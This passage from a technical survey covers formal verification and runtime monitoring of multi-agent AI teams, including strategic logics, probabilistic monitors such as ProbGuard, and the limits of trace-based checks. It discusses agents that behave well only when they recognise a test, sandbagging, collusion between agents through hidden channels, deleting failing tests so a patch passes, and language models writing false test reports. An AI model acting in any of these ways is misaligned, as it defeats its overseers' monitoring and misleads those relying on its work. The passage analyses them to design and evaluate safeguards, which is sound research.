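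If every message is possible in both cases, no finite number of runs can show with certainty whether such a rule holds. Xu shows that detecting a difference of ε between the two distributions takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε². Detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes on the order of a hundred runs with the finding and a hundred without, and detecting a difference of one point takes on the order of ten thousand of each. A later section covers such estimates.

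Random variation also creates a tradeoff between missed leaks and false alarms. If a message has ten parts and each varies independently at random in one pair of runs out of ten, a monitor that compares all ten parts will flag 65% of harmless pairs (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In Xu's experiment, monitors that compared only the requested value flagged 0.9% of harmless pairs but caught only 1.4% of leaks in passing remarks. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of those leaks but flagged 75.7% of harmless pairs.

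### The same behaviour in tests and in use

Safety testing assumes that an agent behaves in use as it did in the tests. This is also a property of pairs of runs, and it has the same form as F:

∀π ∀π′. (act_π = act_π′) W (task_π ≠ task_π′)

Here *act* stands for the agent's actions and *task* for all its inputs except the signs that it is being tested. Those signs take the place of the confidential finding. Good behaviour in a test is equally consistent with an agent that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

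Xu names this property and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, as candidates for paired runs but tests neither. The closest experiment tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, by reversing the user's stated opinion in the second run. Accuracy with two runs and a rule averaged 83.9% across seven models, but ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on leaked data but at chance on sycophancy, so a monitoring model that compares runs well for one property may fail on another.

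The formula needs exceptions, as F did. An agent may reasonably delete files on a server it knows is a test server, and the strict version would count this as inconsistent. An agent that deletes customer data in both settings also satisfies the formula, so it has to be used together with the other requirements.

The pair of runs is also hard to obtain. A tester can replay a task from real use with signs of a test added, but the run without those signs usually takes place in a test environment too. If the agent recognises the test environment in both runs, they may match even though it would act differently in real use.

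## What agents are able to do and what they know

Requirement G is that the reviewer can prevent a merge whatever the agents do. This is a claim about strategic ability, the power of an agent or group to bring about an outcome whatever the others do. A reviewer who has approved every patch so far may still have this power, and one who has stopped several merges may lack it if the agents have another route they have not tried.

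### Alternating-time temporal logic

CTL's path quantifiers cannot express G. "Some path has no merge" is true even if the agents alone decide whether to merge, since they may choose not to. "No path has a merge" would mean that the team never merges anything. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced a logic (ATL) with quantifiers between these two. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, where A is a set of agents, means that the agents in A can choose their moves so that ψ holds however the others move. Requirement G becomes

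⟨⟨reviewer⟩⟩ G ¬merge

The operator G still means "always" and is unrelated to the requirement's label. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "on some path" if A contains every agent and "on all paths" if A is empty.

ATL needs a richer model than a plain process graph, called a *concurrent game structure*. At each state, every agent has a list of possible moves, and their combined moves determine the next state. A strategy is a function that gives an agent's next move for every possible history. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at a state if there are strategies, one for each agent in A, such that every run compatible with them satisfies ψ.

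As written, the formula covers only a reviewer who starts objecting at the beginning of the run. Alur and colleagues have a similar example with a train and a controller at a railway crossing, where the controller must *always* have the power to keep out a train that has no permission to enter:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G((outside ∧ ¬permission) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ G outside)

Once the controller has given permission, the train decides whether to enter. The manager of the code-review team similarly has to decide whether the reviewer can still prevent a merge after approving a patch. If so, the workflow needs a way to withdraw approvals.

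### Why one run cannot settle requirement G

Suppose the reviewer either objects or stays silent, while the agents simultaneously choose between the normal merge route and an emergency route for urgent fixes. An objection blocks both routes in workflow 1 but only the normal route in workflow 2.

| Reviewer | Agents | Workflow 1 | Workflow 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| objects | normal route | no merge | no merge |
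| objects | emergency route | no merge | merge |
| stays silent | normal route | merge | merge |
| stays silent | emergency route | merge | merge |

G holds in workflow 1, where an objection always stops the merge, and fails in workflow 2. Two runs are possible in both workflows. In one, the reviewer objects, the agents take the normal route, and the objection stops the merge. In the other, the reviewer stays silent and the patch is merged. Because each run can occur whether or not G holds, neither can establish or refute G.

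Even the run that distinguishes the workflows, in which an objection is followed by an emergency merge, proves only that this objection was not enough. Refuting G requires showing that the agents can counter every strategy available to the reviewer, including those the reviewer did not try.

Whether G holds also depends on the timing of the moves. Suppose the team has two release branches, and at each step the reviewer can lock one at the same time as the agents choose one to merge into. Whichever branch the reviewer locks, the agents may have chosen the other, so G fails. The agents cannot force a merge either, because the reviewer may guess right each time. If the reviewer sees the agents' choice before locking a branch, G holds.

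### Checking requirement G on a model

With a complete game structure, a program can check G by elimination:

1. Start with all states in which no merge has taken place.
2. Remove every state where, for each move of the reviewer, the agents have a reply that leads out of the set.
3. Repeat until no more states drop out.

G holds if the starting state is not eliminated. In workflow 2, it is eliminated in the first round, because the agents can take the emergency route if there is an objection and either route if there is none.

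For full ATL, Alur and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. The number of transitions can be huge because the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of variables in the system's description.

ATL allows only one temporal operator after each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Its extension ATL\* allows any LTL formula there. For example, ⟨⟨reviewer⟩⟩ G(report → F handled) means that the reviewer can ensure that the team meets requirement C. Checking ATL\* can take doubly exponential time. In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) present what they describe as the first dedicated tool for it. The tool turns the LTL part into an automaton and solves a game on the combination of automaton and system. It is considerably faster when the system's runs are finite than when they are infinite.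 They tested it on synthetic benchmarks and one scenario with attackers and defenders of a computer network. Every agent saw the entire state in all of these tests.

### Agents that see only part of the state

The reviewer sees only a summary of the team's state. If two histories look the same to the reviewer, the reviewer's strategy must prescribe the same move after both. Researchers call such a strategy *uniform*.

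G can still hold under this restriction, because a reviewer who rejects everything needs no information. G therefore guarantees control over merges, but not the more useful ability to reject harmful patches and approve harmless ones. If a harmful patch and a harmless one come with the same summary, no uniform strategy can reject the first and approve the second, even though each patch has a right answer.

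How hard it is to check an ATL formula depends on what the agents see and remember.

| Who must bring about the outcome | What they see | What they remember | Difficulty of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any group | the whole state | everything | polynomial time |
| Any group | part of the state | nothing, or a fixed amount | decidable, but probably not in polynomial time |
| One agent, if agents take turns | part of the state | everything | exponential time |
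| A group of agents with different views | part of the state | everything | undecidable in general |

The second row comes from Vester (2013), *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*. The exact complexity class is Δ₂ᵖ, the problems a program can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. Vester also proved that the problem becomes undecidable again for three or more players whose memory must be finite but has no fixed limit.

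Alur and colleagues had based the last row on an unpublished result by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave a full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. For any Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer, they construct a game in which agents 1 and 2 try to avoid an error state. A third agent's choices determine which cell of the machine's tape a run represents, but agents 1 and 2 each see only part of this. If agent 1 cannot tell two neighbouring positions apart, it must make the same move in both, and the same is true of agent 2 for the next pair of positions. These matching moves carry information along the tape, so the two agents can avoid an error only by moving as the machine would. They can avoid one forever if and only if the machine never halts, which no program can decide for every machine.

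A program can therefore always decide whether G holds when there is one reviewer and the agents take turns. If two reviewers see different summaries and must act together to prevent a merge, no program can decide this for every such team, though one may still solve particular cases. The manager can avoid the problem by letting the reviewers share everything they see, so that they count as one agent, or by looking only for strategies with a fixed amount of memory.

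An engineer can also make G true by design. If every merge must pass through a gate that requires a fresh approval, and only the reviewer can issue one, the reviewer can prevent a merge by not approving it. This design replaces a claim about strategies with a safety property that a monitor can enforce. As with the engine of Prifti and colleagues, the gate works only if no agent can forge an approval and no route bypasses it, but the emergency route in workflow 2 does bypass it.

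### Requirement H: a fact, a report and knowledge

Requirement H is that the Committer knows that the tests passed. Epistemic logic defines knowledge using the same idea of states that look alike. An agent *a* knows φ, written K_a φ, if φ is true in every situation compatible with what *a* has observed. H becomes K_Committer *pass*, where *pass* means that the tests passed on the proposed version.

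van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, combine this logic with ATL. In such a language, a manager can require that the TestRunner be able to inform the Committer: ⟨⟨TestRunner⟩⟩ F K_Committer *pass*.

Whether the tests passed, whether a message reported a pass, and whether the Committer knows of the pass are three separate matters:

| Situation | Tests passed | Committer received a pass report | Committer knows |
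|---|---|---|---|
| The report is still in transit | yes | no | no |
| A broken script reports a pass after a failure | no | yes | no |
| The report is true, but the script could also have sent it after a failure | yes | yes | no |
| The report is true, and the TestRunner can send it only after a pass | yes | yes | yes |
| No report has arrived, but the Orchestrator has proposed a merge, which it can do only after a pass | yes | no | yes |

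The third and fourth situations can leave identical traces, because they differ only in what else could have happened. A monitor therefore can't decide H from the trace alone; it also needs a model of when the TestRunner can send a pass report. With such a model, a program can work out before the run which observations give the Committer knowledge, as Graf, Peled and Quinton do for distributed systems.

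Such a model is credible if the TestRunner is an ordinary program that copies the test result into a message. It is much less credible if a language model writes the report, because it might write "all tests passed" whatever the result. The Committer then never knows the result in the strict sense, however reliable past reports have been. Having the test program sign its own result would fix this. For the same reason, the merge guard in Causal Past Logic amounts to H only if the reported status is always correct.

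Under this definition, an agent also knows everything that follows from its observations, including conclusions it never draws. A Committer based on a language model may have the report in its context and overlook it. H can therefore be true in a run where the Committer wrongly refuses to merge.

### Common knowledge over unreliable channels

Some tasks require agents to know what the others know. Suppose the team and the outside agent must both switch to a new version of the library, because the program breaks if only one of them does. The Orchestrator proposes the switch and the outside agent confirms. The Orchestrator then knows that the outside agent received the proposal, but the outside agent doesn't know whether its confirmation arrived. The Orchestrator can acknowledge the confirmation, but then it doesn't know whether the acknowledgment arrived, and the same problem recurs with each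 further message.

*Common knowledge* of the plan means that both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In 1984 Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved that if messages can get lost, exchanging them cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge anyway. They also showed that agents need common knowledge to guarantee that they act at the same time.

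Suppose a protocol for the library guarantees that both sides switch or neither does, and that neither switches if no message arrives. Among the runs in which both switch, choose one with the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last delivered message never learns whether it arrived, so the sender would still switch if that message and all later ones were lost. By the guarantee, the other side would switch too. Both sides would then switch in a run with fewer delivered messages, which contradicts the choice of run. Therefore, neither side ever switches under this protocol.

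Requirement H needs only one level of knowledge, which a single reliable report can provide. For the library, the team can either drop the guarantee and accept a small risk of a mismatch, or support both versions until each side has confirmed the switch.

### Strategy claims at runtime

In *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, Angelo Ferrando and Vadim Malvone seek partial answers in the undecidable case. Their procedure finds parts of the model where every agent can tell all states apart, checks strategic subformulas there with a model checker, and records the results as new propositions. It then deletes the remaining ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ operators, which leaves an LTL formula that an ordinary monitor can check.

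Deleting the operators limits what a verdict can prove. If the monitor reports *satisfied*, all agents together can achieve the goal, because they have just done so. If it reports *violated*, the goal does not hold on every path. Neither verdict shows whether the group named in the formula can achieve the goal. For G, the remaining formula is G ¬merge, which a monitor can never report as satisfied. A violation shows only that a merge is possible, which the manager already knew.

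Ferrando and Malvone overstate the result of a violation when they paraphrase it as "if the agents do not cooperate, they cannot achieve the goal", since the run may have failed because of one bad choice. In their soundness theorem, they go further and treat a violation as proof that even all agents together cannot reach the goal. This does not follow. In workflow 2, for example, the reviewer and the agents could together have avoided a merge, even if a particular run ended in one.

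The tool reached a verdict on more than 80% of the randomly generated models, with 10,000 models for each level of missing information. The paper doesn't separate verdicts about the original group from the weaker verdicts, and no realistic models were available to test. The method also needs a full game structure, including which states each agent can tell apart, but the workflow graphs that Agentproof extracts don't include the agents' separate moves or what each agent can observe.

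A different approach replaces knowledge with degrees of belief. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, give each proposition an opinion made up of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. An agent with *r* observations for a proposition and *s* against it has

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

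The opinion is (0, 0, 1) with no observations and (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) with nine observations on each side. Both correspond to a probability of one half if neither answer was initially more likely, but a cautious manager may want the Committer to ask for more tests in the first case and investigate the conflict in the second.

In Subjective LTL, the operators F ("eventually") and G ("always") combine opinions over time. The user chooses how to combine them and how much belief is enough for a verdict. In one synthetic example, an agent is confident for a long time that its situation is safe, then briefly loses confidence. With a threshold of 0.8, G *safe* is satisfied under two ways of combining the opinions and refuted under a third. Herd and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, since some applications should tolerate a brief misclassification. But "always safe" may then be satisfied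 even though the agent briefly had good reason to think otherwise, which would make it a poor rule for irreversible actions such as deleting data.

The monitor needs the agent's opinions at every step. A vision system may supply usable confidence values, but when a language model writes "I am 90% sure", the figure is just more generated text, and someone must test whether such figures match the model's accuracy. Even accurate opinions would not establish H, because an agent can have strong evidence for a false belief.

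### Collusion

Collusion is cooperation between agents against the interests of those they work for. It can occur in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at $100, $90 and $40. If all bid honestly, the first wins and pays $90. If the second agrees to bid zero, the first pays $40, and the two can share the $50 saved. A message check would accept the zero bid, because an honest bidder with no interest in the item would also bid zero.

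Albayaydh and Zhao could measure honesty in their auction experiment because they had written each agent's true valuation into its prompt. A monitor between two companies' agents has no such information. It can check only observable behavior as a proxy for honesty, such as whether bidders obey a ban on private messages. For the code-review team, similar rules might forbid the TestRunner and the Security agent from exchanging messages before they report, or forbid any agent from approving its own patch.

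There is a good case for such rules because a program can enforce them without information about anyone's goals, and they can prevent harm whatever its cause. Auditors have long used the same approach with people, for example by requiring that one employee order goods and another pay for them.

But agents can also collude without messages. Two copies of the same language model may both overlook the same type of flaw, whether or not they intend to help each other. A monitor that flags suspicious agreement would also flag two honest agents that both approve a good patch. Agents may also communicate through file names or the timing of permitted messages.

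Designers can use ATL to require that agents be unable to force a merge, so that safety doesn't depend on detecting a conspiracy. The formula for G quantifies over everything the other agents might do, including anything they plan together. If G holds, they cannot force a merge past a reviewer who keeps objecting. G does not prevent them from persuading the reviewer to approve, because the reviewer then still has the power to stop the merge but doesn't use it.

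### Intent

When an agent deletes a failing test, the trace records the same event whether the agent judged the test obsolete, made a mistake, or wanted its patch to pass.

Some older agent designs made goals easier to inspect. *Runtime Verification of Agent Properties*, by Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes agents written as logic programs that store their goals as data. One rule forbids an agent to drop an unachieved goal before its deadline. A supervising part of the agent checks such rules periodically and can revise the agent's knowledge after a violation. The researchers had not fully implemented the approach. It also relies on stored goals directly affecting the agent's actions. A language model may write down a plan, but the plan is part of its output and may not match what drives its behaviour.

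Instead of a rule about intent, specifications usually use a rule about actions, such as "no agent may delete a test that its own patch fails". This may be better for preventing harm, since an accidental deletion hides the fault just as well as a deliberate one. But the rule also blocks the removal of obsolete tests, and an agent determined to pass could weaken the test instead of deleting it. The manager also can't tell from a violation alone how to respond, since a mistake may call for clearer instructions, while a deliberate deletion is a reason to distrust the agent's other work.

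Paired runs can supply some of the missing evidence. A tester can give the agent the same obsolete test twice, once with a patch that passes it and once with a patch that fails it. If the agent regularly deletes the test only when the patch fails, the failure is influencing the decision. The agent may still have an innocent reason. For example, it may examine a test closely only after a failure, so the tester would also have to vary how closely the agent examines the test.

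## Probability and prediction

Under requirement I, fewer than one run in a hundred may lose data. The requirement is a claim about a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible run, so a single run can neither satisfy nor violate it. A team that meets the requirement may still lose data once in 200 runs, and a team that loses data half the time also produces runs without a loss.

Requirement F concerned sets of runs, but requirement I also depends on how likely each run is, so even the complete set of possible runs is not enough to check it. Two teams may be able to produce the same traces, yet one loses data in 0.1% of its runs and the other in 50%. The rate also depends on the work, so the manager has to decide which tasks the hundred runs come from. The manager also has to define what counts as a loss.

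### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the team completes *n* test runs without losing data. If each run loses data with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.01, the manager needs enough runs that a team with a rate of exactly 0.01 would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

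The manager needs 299 clean runs, meaning runs without data loss, or 473 runs if the test allows one loss. The manager has to fix the number in advance, because someone who restarts the count after every loss will eventually get 299 clean runs from almost any team. The test is also hard to pass, even for a team that meets requirement I. A team that loses data once in 200 runs meets it but has only a 22% chance of 299 clean runs in a row.

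Independence is a strong assumption for runs that share a prompt, a cache or a server. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that such shared conditions can only make an unbroken series of successes more likely than the formula predicts. For example, suppose one software release in ten has a fault that makes 10% of runs lose data, while the other releases never lose any. The average rate is 1%, but 299 test runs on a single release have a 90% chance of all being clean. Those clean runs support a claim only about the release tested.

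### Reach probabilities in a Markov chain

Testing whole runs ignores near misses. A model of the steps can use them. A discrete-time Markov chain is a finite set of states with a probability P(s, s′) for each step from s to s′, where the probabilities of all steps out of a state add up to 1. The next state depends only on the current one. Here is a made-up chain for the code-review team, in which *unsaved* means that an agent has changed files without a backup:

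| From | to working | to unsaved | to loss | to finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| unsaved | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |

A run that reaches *loss* or *finished* stays there.

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) in 1994 for such models. In place of CTL's path quantifiers it has a probability operator. The formula P<θ [ψ] is true at a state if a run from that state satisfies ψ with probability below θ. Requirement I becomes

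P<0.01 [F loss]

Let x be the probability of ever reaching *loss* from *working*, and y the same probability from *unsaved*. Each is the average of the values at the next state:

x = 0.60x + 0.10y

y = 0.80x + 0.16y + 0.04

The first equation gives x = y/4. Substituting this into the second gives 0.64y = 0.04, so y = 0.0625 and x ≈ 0.0156. The team loses data in about 1.6% of its runs and fails requirement I. If the 0.04 were 0.02, with the difference added to the chance of staying in *unsaved*, x would be about 0.8% and the team would pass, so an error of two percentage points in one estimate can reverse the verdict.

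Predictions also depend on the *finished* state. The chain that Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) fitted to 357 agent runs in *SafetyDrift* has no state for finishing a task, so a simulated run continues until there is a violation. They concluded from this chain that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised, although 171 of the runs ended without a violation. In practice they use the probability of a violation within five steps, which PCTL can express by putting a step limit on F.

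### How ProbGuard learns a chain

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, presented a monitor that learns the chain from recorded runs and intervenes before the agent reaches an unsafe state. They now call it ProbGuard. In one example, a simulated household robot must not run a microwave with a fork inside. The method has five steps:

1. Record runs of the agent on a range of tasks.
2. Choose yes-or-no statements about the situation, such as "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Their truth values make up the abstract state, so two statements give four states.
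3. Count the moves between abstract states. In the example, 31 of 184 moves out of the starting state lead to one particular neighbour, so that move gets a probability of about 17%.
4. Add a small constant to the count of every move that is physically possible, so that a rare move does not get probability zero. Researchers call this Laplace smoothing.
5. Compute the probability of staying safe from each state with the model checker PRISM. During a run, look up the current state and intervene if the value is below a threshold.

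The risk in the example is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside. With a limit of 5%, ProbGuard intervenes two steps before the hazard. Its interventions come from AgentSpec and include stopping the robot and having the language model reconsider.

Smoothing is a problem for limits as low as the one in requirement I. Suppose a state has three possible successors, one of them a loss, and none of 30 recorded visits led to the loss. Adding 1 to each count still gives the loss a probability of 1/33, or about 3%.

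### Why it concentrates on "never reach a violation"

ProbGuard's rules have the form AG ¬unsafe, which is false if any possible path reaches an unsafe state. ProbGuard therefore computes the probability that a run satisfies G ¬unsafe instead. This equals 1 minus the probability of reaching an unsafe state, which a program can compute before the run by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. The statistical guarantee that Wang and Sun rely on also covers reach probabilities.

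Many ordering rules fit this form once the state includes enough history. For requirement A, an engineer can pair abstract states with the states of the automaton built earlier, as Agentproof does with graph nodes. The engineer can then compute the probability of reaching *violated*. For some traffic laws, Wang and Sun look back over the last 100 time frames and record in the state whether the car has broken the law.

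The method is less suited to requirement E, that an exit always remains reachable. Whether E holds depends on which moves exist, and smoothing gives a positive probability to every move listed as possible. The verdict would therefore depend on that list rather than on the recorded runs.

### Results in homes and on roads

The household tests used GPT-4o-mini and 30 recorded runs per task. The AgentSpec row comes from the first release.

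| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| ProbGuard, stops below 90% safe | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| ProbGuard, stops below 70% safe | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| ProbGuard, stops below 50% safe | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| ProbGuard, stops below 30% safe | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| ProbGuard, asks the model to reconsider below 90% safe | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting reduces unsafe runs by 94%, but it also reduces completed runs by more than 80%. AgentSpec's hand-written rules did better on both measures than the two looser stopping thresholds. Asking the model to reconsider is the most useful setting, though it still reduces completions by about a fifth. A run may count as both unsafe and completed, so the table does not show how many tasks the robot finished safely.

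In the driving tests, Wang and Sun measured whether ProbGuard predicted violations in seven simulated scenarios. They did not test whether intervening would have prevented them. The first release expressed its thresholds as risks, while the current version uses the probability of staying safe. On the same scale, the first release's predictions and the current version's false alarms are:

| Intervene when the chance of staying safe is below | Scenarios with the violation predicted | Warning time | Safe runs flagged |
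|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |
| 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.3 | 1 of 7 | 0.35 seconds | 0% |

The first release's headline result, perfect prediction up to 38.66 seconds ahead, therefore comes from a setting that also flagged every safe run. Wang and Sun recommend 0.3 as a practical threshold. If the driving results carried over unchanged, as the repeated figure of 38.66 seconds suggests, ProbGuard would miss six of the seven violations at that threshold.

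The estimates for a left turn help explain the false alarms. Even with no vehicle or pedestrian to yield to, the chain gives a collision risk of 42% when the car is moving and 47% when it is nearly stationary. A monitor with a 30% risk threshold will therefore intervene in both states.

Thirty runs is also a small sample. Wang and Sun calculate that estimating a reach probability to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs. Checking Requirement I would take many more, because an error of ten percentage points is much larger than its 1% limit.

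### What the abstract state leaves out

A chain can predict violations only if its states record the facts that violations depend on. Dhodapkar and Pishori derived five risk levels from the most sensitive data an agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. When they pooled all tasks, an agent at *mild* risk had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% at *critical* risk. The order is backwards because the states omitted the type of task. Mild states came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation.

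Separate chains for each type of task fixed the order. A monitor using them caught 94.7% of violations in 72 test runs and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. But simply flagging every communication or data-handling task from the start would do about as well. Across all 357 runs, that rule would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%) and flag 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that following the agent's steps helped.

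The violation labels also depended mostly on tool names and file sensitivity, and not on what an email contained, so a properly anonymised summary could count as a leak.

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reimplemented ProbGuard for general agent traces without hand-made predicates and used it to predict failed tasks. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a failing run above a successful one, was between 0.53 and 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test used a stripped-down ProbGuard on a different kind of failure, but it suggests that ProbGuard's results in homes and on roads depend on predicates chosen for those domains.

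A monitor cannot always determine which abstract state the agent is in. Suppose a file is confidential with probability 10% and a recipient is external with probability 10%. If the two are independent, the risk of a leak is 1%, but if confidential files tend to go to external recipients, it can be as high as 10%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) computes an upper bound on the risk without assuming independence. Using this bound to decide which actions to block is safer, but it may block more harmless ones.

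### What the agent remembers

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. This assumption is doubtful for a language model agent, because the model usually has earlier steps in its context. A coding agent that has failed to repair a patch five times may be more likely to delete the failing test than one that has failed once, even if both are in the state *repair*.

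A statistical test rejected the Markov assumption in Dhodapkar and Pishori's data. The current risk level alone predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, and adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%. Their monitor detected the same share of violations either way, so the assumption can fail without making a monitor worse. There is less room for error in a close decision, such as whether a system meets requirement I's 1% limit.

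*Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends two checks before using a Markov chain. The first compares the time to success in the model and in the traces. The second tests whether adding the previous state improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. On 15 sets of artificial traces in which each state depended on the two before it, only the second check detected the problem, and it did so every time. The paper leaves tests on raw traces from real agent benchmarks for future work.

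An engineer can fix an assumption that doesn't hold by adding history to the state, such as the number of failed repairs. Each state then appears in fewer recorded runs, which makes its probabilities less certain.

### When the model, tools or other agents change

The recorded runs must also resemble those in deployment. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from customer service runs of four language models, and it could replay every step of all four models' runs. They take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does. But replay checks only which actions can follow which. Two models may have the same possible actions but take the dangerous one at very different rates, and requirement I depends on those rates.

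Changes affect the premises in different ways:

| Change | Does the state keep what matters? | Is the current state enough? | Do the old probabilities hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Often, if the predicates describe files and approvals | Perhaps not, if the new model makes more use of its history | No, they need new runs |
| New tool | Not if it can lose data in a way that no predicate covers | Not if it has hidden state, such as a delayed deletion | New moves have no recorded counts |
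| Different partner agents | Not if their plans or permissions matter | Not if they remember earlier exchanges | No, even if the monitored agent is unchanged |

If the model separates the agent's choices from their effects, the part that describes the effects may remain valid when the agent is replaced. A *Markov decision process* separates them by giving each action its own set of probabilities for what happens next. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) learned one from simulations of AI-controlled physical systems and used it to decide when to switch to a safer controller.

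An attacker is harder to model because they can learn which states trigger the monitor and look for a route that avoids them. The monitor also changes the agent's behaviour, and a chain learned without interventions does not predict how the agent responds to a warning. Engineers therefore need new runs with the monitor switched on to check requirement I. *PrefixGuard* (2026) learns to warn of failure from the final outcomes of past runs, but does not measure its performance on unseen tasks and agents.

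### Properties with values

Under Requirement I, a run that loses one temporary file counts the same as a run that deletes a customer database. A quantitative property instead gives each run a value, such as the number of files lost or the longest delay. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends the theory of safety and liveness to such properties.

Let Φ(f) be the value of an infinite run f. The property Φ is safe if every false claim of the form "Φ(f) is at least v" becomes impossible after finitely many events. In symbols, whenever Φ(f) ≱ v, some finite beginning s of f satisfies

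sup_g Φ(sg) ≱ v

where the supremum (sup) is the least upper bound of the values over all continuations g. For a liveness property, some claims of this form can never be ruled out. With the values 0 for a violation and 1 for satisfaction, these definitions reduce to the usual ones.

The time the team takes to handle a report can give a run several different values:

| Value of the run | Claim that a monitor can refute |
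|---|---|
| Shortest handling time | "at least v", once the team handles a report faster |
| Longest handling time | "at most v", once a report has waited longer |
| Long-run average | neither, since later reports can still change it |

The deadline version of requirement C limits the longest handling time. A monitor that records that time can report how late the team was, not just that it was late. It can also display a running average, but no finite part of an infinite run determines the long-run average.

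Henzinger and colleagues prove that every quantitative property is the minimum, run by run, of a safety property and a liveness property. This generalises Alpern and Schneider's theorem, because taking the minimum of two yes-or-no values is the same as joining them with "and". They also show that a finite-state monitor can approximate a property as closely as desired if finite observation can refute false lower and upper bounds to within some fixed error. Discounted cost, in which later events count for less, is a standard example of such a property.

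Signal temporal logic, a language for physical systems, gives each run a *robustness* value that measures how far the run is from breaking a rule. In Xie and colleagues' example of a car with a speed limit of 60 km/h, a value of −2 means the car has broken the limit. Wang and Sun object that such values are hard to compare between rules, since one may be in kilometres per hour and another in metres, whereas probabilities always run from 0 to 1. But a probability does not measure how severe the violation would be.

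For data loss, the manager needs both. One option is to keep the limit of one run in a hundred for recoverable losses and set a limit of one in a thousand for permanent losses. Supporting the stricter limit at 95% confidence takes 2,995 independent runs without a permanent loss.

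## The meaning of text and the correctness of the specification

Requirement J is that the summary the reviewer reads is not misleading. As a formula it is one of the simplest on the list:

G(summary → ¬misleading)

This is a safety property, and its monitor needs only two states. But the logic doesn't determine whether a summary is misleading. That requires a labeller, a program that decides whether an atomic proposition is true of a piece of text.

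For *merge* or *approve*, the labeller can be a few lines of code that look up the name of an event, but *misleading* is harder to label. Suppose a summary reads "All 212 tests passed, and the Security agent found no critical issues." Every word may be true even though the TestRunner skipped the forty tests that cover the changed file. The same summary would be fine in a run with no skipped tests, so the labeller needs the earlier events as well as the text. Even with those events, whether the summary is misleading depends on what the reviewer will infer from it, and careful people may disagree about that. If two people agree on only 90% of summaries, it isn't clear what it would mean for a labeller to be 95% accurate.

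### Labeller, formula and requirement

A monitor may report no violation of J even though the reviewer has approved a patch under a false impression. The fault can be in any of three places:

- *The labeller.* It marks the summary about the 212 tests as not misleading.
- *The formula.* The manager forgets the G and writes summary → ¬misleading, which applies only to the first event of the trace. The monitor ignores every later summary.
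- *The requirement.* The team sends no summary at all, and the reviewer approves the patch unread. The labels and the formula are both correct, but J only forbids bad summaries and doesn't demand a good one.

A manager can test the labeller on messages that people have already judged, and the formula on short traces with known verdicts. Neither test will reveal that J allows a missing summary unless someone thinks of that case.

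### How small errors add up

Suppose the manager applies J to every message the reviewer reads, and the labeller wrongly flags a harmless message with probability ε. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of *n* messages is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Error per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
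| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A single false alarm moves the monitor permanently to *violated*. If the labeller wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the monitor therefore marks almost two-thirds of harmless 100-message runs as violated. Keeping that share below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.05% per message.

Missed violations don't accumulate in this way. If the labeller misses one in ten misleading messages and a run contains exactly one such message, the monitor has a 10% chance of missing it, however long the run is.

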